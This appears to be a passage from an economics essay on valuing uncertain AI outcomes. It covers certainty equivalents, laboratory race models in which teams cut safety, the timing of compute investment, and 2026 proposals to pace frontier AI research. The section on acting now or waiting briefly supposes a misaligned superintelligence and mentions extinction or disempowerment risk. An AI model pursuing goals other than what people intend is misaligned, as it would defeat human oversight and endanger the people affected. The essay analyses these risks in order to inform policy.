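The same test works for a simple distribution of AI's effects. Suppose the chance that consumption rises at least x-fold is 1/x, so there is a 10% chance of at least 10x and a 1% chance of at least 100x. The table caps the outcome at higher and higher levels. In the last column, consumption falls by the same factors instead, with the same probabilities.

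| Largest change allowed | Mean, gains | Certainty equivalent, gains (γ = 2) | Certainty equivalent, losses (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3x | 1.98x | 0.30x |
| 100-fold | 5.6x | 2.00x | 0.18x |
| 1,000-fold | 7.9x | 2.00x | 0.13x |
| Million-fold | 14.8x | 2.00x | 0.07x |

The mean gain does not converge, so it depends entirely on the largest gain the forecaster counts. The certainty equivalent of the gains converges almost immediately, but with losses of the same size it keeps shrinking towards zero. Forecasters valuing a possible boom for people with γ = 2 can therefore describe its size quite roughly, but they need to be more precise about catastrophes.

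### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Many people object to letting very unlikely outcomes determine a decision. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If a collision would reduce consumption to zero, the utility function in Weitzman's theorem implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. Gains produce a similar absurdity when there is no risk aversion. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillionfold rise in consumption adds 1,000 times current consumption to the mean, although nobody could tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

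Assigning finite values resolves both cases. When γ is 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite consumption is worth a billionth of today's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent per person, or $3 million for a country of 300 million people. That is a sensible amount to spend on looking for asteroids, and far less than $10 trillion. The figure counts only people alive today, so someone who values a very large number of future lives would still face the problem.

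Ignoring every probability below some threshold is a worse solution, because whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on the length of time considered. A risk of one in a thousand each year looks negligible, but it adds up to almost 10% over a century.

The objection also applies to fewer AI forecasts than it might seem. Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth by 2100 and the median AI researcher's 5% probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment may both be wrong, but neither is tiny. The objection is much stronger against a valuation that depends on growth of a millionfold or more, where both the probability and the payoff are guesses.

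Weitzman argues that the more speculative an estimate of a disaster's probability is, the more seriously a risk-averse person should take the disaster, because not knowing the odds makes the tail of the distribution fatter. He is right about the tail, but a fatter tail doesn't always change which policy is best. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice of policy, however much they reduce expected welfare. To compare two AI policies, an analyst needs to know how each one changes the tail, which may be easier to judge than the size of the tail itself.

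### Building a valuation

A good valuation starts with several complete models and a probability for each. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) reviews models in which AI lowers growth, raises it permanently, makes it accelerate forever, or makes output infinite in finite time. They note that rapid growth would eventually run into limits such as land or energy. Because the models differ in basic assumptions, such as whether machines can fully replace workers, averaging their parameters would produce a model that nobody believes. It is better to run each model over its own range of inputs, including limits, and then pool the outcomes, weighted by the models' probabilities.

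Percentiles should come from the pooled distribution, not from averaging each forecast's percentiles. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 climate studies, and Nordhaus objected that this exaggerates the uncertainty when the studies are partly independent. In his example, one group has ten observations of a quantity and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper bounds gives a margin about 18 times too wide, because the small sample should hardly count. Forecasts of AI's value differ both in their measurements of the same quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, and in their theories of growth. Combining the measurements should narrow the range, but disagreement between the theories should keep it wide.

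The results should include percentiles as well as the probability of each scenario. In the gamble between 1.5x and 100x, the 89th percentile is 1.5x and the 91st is 100x, so readers who see only one of them will be badly misled. Wachter and Wachter report such results well. If no further AI boom occurs before 2031, they expect AI to have added 30% to output by 2050, with a 90th percentile of 58%. If two occur, they expect 200%, with a 90th percentile of about 400%. Readers who disagree with the 25% probability of each case can change it without rebuilding the model.

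A valuation needs to consider growth, its distribution and the risk of catastrophe together in each scenario. Jones argues that AI is most likely to be dangerous when it greatly raises living standards. Suppose the overall risk of extinction is 1% and the chance of a 100x explosion is 10%. Whether the explosion is good then depends on how the two are related. If the risk of extinction is the same with or without an explosion, the explosion is clearly good. If extinction can happen only in an explosion, the explosion carries a 10% risk. On Jones's scale with γ at 2, a 100x rise is worth a risk of at most 9.4% compared with a safe 1.5x rise, so the explosion is bad.

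The same applies to who gets the gains. If total consumption rises 100x in an explosion but a typical household's consumption halves, that household's certainty equivalent for the original gamble is 1.25x instead of 1.66x. Redistribution could change this. Chen argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful government transfers effective. If output rose a hundredfold, a government that taxed 10% of it and wasted nine-tenths of the revenue would still give people as much as the whole economy produces today. A scenario should therefore specify whether a government could and would collect such a tax.

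Each scenario also needs its own discount rate, because the value of an extra dollar differs so much between them. Suppose γ is 2 and, for simplicity, people are not impatient. A bond that pays $100 in every scenario is worth $44 if consumption rises 1.5x and one cent if it rises 100x. Weighting these values by the original probabilities makes the bond worth $40 today. An analyst who based a single discount rate on the mean rise of 11.35x would value it at 78 cents.

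This matters most for assets that pay in only one scenario. A share that pays $10,000 only in the 100x case has an expected payoff of $1,000 but is worth ten cents. An insurance contract that pays $100 only if consumption falls to 0.1x, which has a 1% chance, has an expected payoff of $1 but is worth $100, if the insurer can still pay.

Finally, a valuation should state which of its results depend on the tail. Analysts can check this by changing the extreme outcomes one at a time. In the original gamble, raising the size of the explosion from 100x to 1,000x raises the mean from 11x to 101x, but the certainty equivalent with γ at 2 stays at about 1.67x. With a 1% chance of a fall to 0.1x, the certainty equivalent is 1.44x, and doubling that chance lowers it to 1.27x but barely changes the mean. Better evidence about how large an explosion could get would therefore mainly affect the mean, while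 better evidence about the chance of catastrophe would mainly affect the certainty equivalent.

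## How the spread should enter strategic decisions

A company's rivals respond to its plans, and a government that waits may learn which scenario it is in. Valuations usually leave out both effects by treating the probabilities as fixed, but either can change which decision is best, even when people agree on the whole distribution of outcomes.

### Prizes for coming first

Suppose two laboratories are each trying to automate AI research. Each can choose a steady plan that takes 24 months, or a gamble with a 60% chance of taking 20 months and a 40% chance of taking 40. The gamble takes 28 months on average, so a laboratory with no rival would choose the steady plan if each month of delay were equally harmful.

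Now suppose the first laboratory to finish wins $100 billion, the other gets nothing, and they split the prize if they tie. Against a steady rival, a laboratory wins 60% of the time if it gambles and 50% if it doesn't. Against a rival that gambles, it wins 50% of the time if it gambles and 40% if it doesn't. In both cases gambling adds ten percentage points, worth $10 billion. If a month of delay costs $1 billion, the four extra months cost $4 billion, so both laboratories gamble. Neither is more likely to win than if both had kept to the steady plan.

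The incentive to gamble depends on how unequally the prize is split. If the loser gets a share, gambling is worthwhile only when the winner gets more than 70%. A laboratory two months behind a steady rival has a much stronger reason to gamble, because its own steady plan is certain to lose. It should gamble whenever the winner gets more than about 53%.

An intelligence explosion could divide AI's economic value very unequally among laboratories. If two laboratories follow the earlier growth formula six months apart, with initial progress of 3x a year and β at 0.5, the leader's algorithms start out 1.7 to 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. Eight years later, they are 42 times as efficient if r is 1.2, but only 1.3 times as efficient if r is 0.8. Uncertainty about r therefore makes the value of second place uncertain too.

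### A race that rewards cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can reduce safety to improve their chance of winning. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

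If nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety of each one.

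The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to 1, because a more cautious leader would tempt the second team to overtake it. With e at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead takes a 70% risk of disaster.

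However, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is most useful as a warning about transparency. Companies that publish how capable their unreleased systems are would help forecasters, but they would also show rivals how close the race is. By contrast, evidence about their safety might help companies enforce an agreement to be more careful. The teams in the model can't prove how careful they are. Armstrong and his coauthors suggest such agreements, as well as merging teams and sharing discoveries.

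### How long leads last

Being first may be worth little if followers catch up quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, or steal secrets. If the estimate is right, copying removes about half of the lead. The larger figure is hypothetical, though, and leads between American companies may differ.

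At today's pace of progress, followers' ability to copy the leader is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months gives lasting control of a market. It is a weaker reason in an intelligence explosion. If ten years of progress fitted into one, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The leader might also keep its best models for its own research, leaving followers less to copy when the lead mattered most.

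### Buying computing power before demand arrives

Rivalry can also determine when a company should invest. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the standard theory of irreversible investment. Its main result is that an investment can be worth postponing even when it is profitable on average.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and nobody would buy it second-hand. It will be worth $150 billion if demand for AI takes off and $70 billion if it doesn't, with equal odds. Building now gains $10 billion on average. A company that waits a year to see what happens can choose to build only if demand takes off, and that option is worth about $23 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If the two values are instead $190 billion and $30 billion, building now still gains $10 billion on average, but waiting is worth about $41 billion.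 The extra variance helps only the company that waits, because it can avoid the bad outcome.

In a version where the project's value keeps fluctuating, the company should invest once the value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, with

b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2i/v²).

Here v is the annual volatility of the project's value and i is the interest rate, which is assumed to equal the share of its value that the project would pay out each year. With i at 4%, the value has to reach twice the cost if v is 20% and 3.7 times the cost if v is 40%.

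Fear of pre-emption can reverse this. The company in the first example should build now if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that a rival will take the whole market while it waits. With the wider spread, the cutoff is 76%. The rival makes the same calculation, so if each expects the other to move soon, both may build long before either knows how strong demand will be.

AI laboratories face this problem because they have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei explained Anthropic's position to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in principle commit to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year from then on. But if it made that commitment and revenue were only $800 billion, Amodei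 said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy.

A longer delay would leave a far larger shortfall. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion and the shortfall $900 billion. At fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion and the shortfall $750 billion. A commitment of $200 billion a year would be affordable at fivefold growth, but would leave a shortfall of $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late. With this smaller commitment, Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers, a risk that Amodei accepts, according to Fortune (2026).

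He is more confident about the technology than about the revenue. He guessed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" was one to two years away, and that trillions in revenue might take another one to five years, though he doubted it would take five. A laboratory could therefore be right about an intelligence explosion and still go bankrupt if the revenue came later than it had planned for.

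Patel objected that a trillion dollars of computing power would be worth buying if a competitor was buying it. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Both arguments are sound, and which is stronger depends on whether the competitor would run out of money before losing its lead.

Large purchases of computing power are less risky for a laboratory than Amodei's example implies. The laboratory can use unsold computing power for research, which doesn't cover the bill but may speed up the next model. It can also share the risk with other companies. Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt to buy chips for Anthropic's use, and Broadcom backs much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google similarly backs the loans for some of the data centres. A laboratory that bears only part of the loss from demand arriving late has more reason to buy early.

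### Acting now or waiting for a signal

Governments also have to decide what to do before they know how fast AI will improve. One argument for waiting is that an *aligned* superintelligence, one that reliably does what people intend, could solve the problems an explosion creates, while a misaligned one would make other preparations pointless. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which will matter little once AI can do it far faster. But they argue that other preparations can't wait.

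| Why it can't wait | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem comes before AI that could solve it | A small group uses moderately advanced AI to seize a country |
| People and institutions need years to change | Negotiating treaties, replacing leaders, training officials |
| Early rules set precedents | Agreements on autonomous weapons and outer space |
| Agreement is harder once the winner is known | A promise by the US and China to share the gains |

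The last example would directly weaken the incentive to race. While neither country knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. In the example of the two laboratories, any agreement that gave the winner less than 70% would make the steady plan the better choice. But the winner would have no reason to share after the race, so the loser would have to trust it to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard.

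Decision-makers can wait for a signal before starting a preparation only if they can finish it in the time between the signal and the event. In Burtsev's five illustrative scenarios, the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence ranges from five months to 72 years. If treaty negotiations began when AI reached human level and took three years, the treaty would come too late in the two fastest scenarios.

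When there is enough time, a measurable trigger can help governments act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without that agreement, each advance might look too small to justify a response.

The threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns whether the feedback can sustain itself. But estimates of the feedback are noisy. If each has a standard error of four percentage points, and a one-point gain in capability really raises research productivity by 9%, about one estimate in 15 will exceed the 15% threshold by chance. Requiring two such estimates in a row would cut false alarms to about one in 220, but officials would have to wait for the second.

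The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the trend in its models' perplexity during pretraining and suggested that companies use this simpler measure for pacing. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, should be easier to track than research productivity, but it misses improvements made after pretraining and doesn't show how much AI speeds up research.

### What a measurement is worth

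Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that AI progress is about to accelerate by itself. Strict safeguards would cost $300 billion. Without them, an acceleration would do $1,000 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $200 billion. If the government had to decide now and cared only about expected cost, it should not adopt the safeguards.

A perfect measurement would let it pay for safeguards only when it needed them, at an average cost of $60 billion, so the measurement would be worth $140 billion. If the measurement were right only 80% of the time, a warning would raise the probability of acceleration to 50% and an all-clear would lower it to about 6%. Acting only after a warning would cost $136 billion on average, so the measurement would be worth $64 billion.

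The imperfect measurement loses this value if it arrives so late that safeguards introduced afterwards fail to prevent $400 billion of the damage. It is also worth nothing if safeguards cost only $50 billion. Even after an all-clear, the expected damage would be $59 billion, which is more than the safeguards cost, so the government should introduce them now whatever the measurement might show.

Cheap preparations usually shouldn't wait for evidence, while expensive restrictions often should, provided the evidence comes in time. The example leaves out risk aversion and the risk of extinction, both of which would favour acting earlier. The rate of efficiency progress is a good thing to measure, since it caused most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation.

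### Buying time

Slower progress would reduce the damage done while governments wait for evidence. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasises that the statement doesn't call for a slowdown now.

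Such tools would be an option, like the right to build a data centre later, and could be worth having even if nobody used them. Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signatories, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

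In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much safer the extra time would make AI. On Jones's figures, giving up a year of 10% growth is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

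Many objections concern who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself. An agreement to slow down could also look like a cartel. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American competition lawyers fear it might be illegal, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed pacing but said companies could start work on safety without an exemption. These objections are strong reasons to have governments set and enforce any limits, but weaker reasons to think that slowing down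 is a mistake.

China is the hardest problem for a slowdown in the US alone. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A year's delay would exceed the current American lead if Chinese progress continued at the same speed. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress would slow because Chinese companies would have less to copy, and expects restrictions on American companies to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a company that gave up half of its compute supply would fall back by about five and a half months. That is most of the present lead, so ChinaTalk's conclusion depends heavily on how much Chinese companies would slow down too.

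A slowdown could also make a later explosion larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for improvement when AI takes over the research, so the software feedback loop would end sooner. If companies kept building data centres while holding back on algorithms, they would have more hardware and more algorithmic improvements left to find when they resumed. This is a good argument against an early slowdown, but it is weaker if the feedback is already strong, and Amodei thinks the feedback has been driving much faster progress since about the summer of 2026.

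Anthropic has since taken a small step on its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said the delay would be longer if security hadn't improved enough by January. Six weeks is about a tenth of the shorter delay he had said could greatly reduce the risks. According to the report's Ukrainian edition, he also wants federal law to limit how fast AI improves itself. Regulators would need a reliable measure of AI's contribution to its own progress to enforce such a limit, but so far even the companies have only rough estimates.
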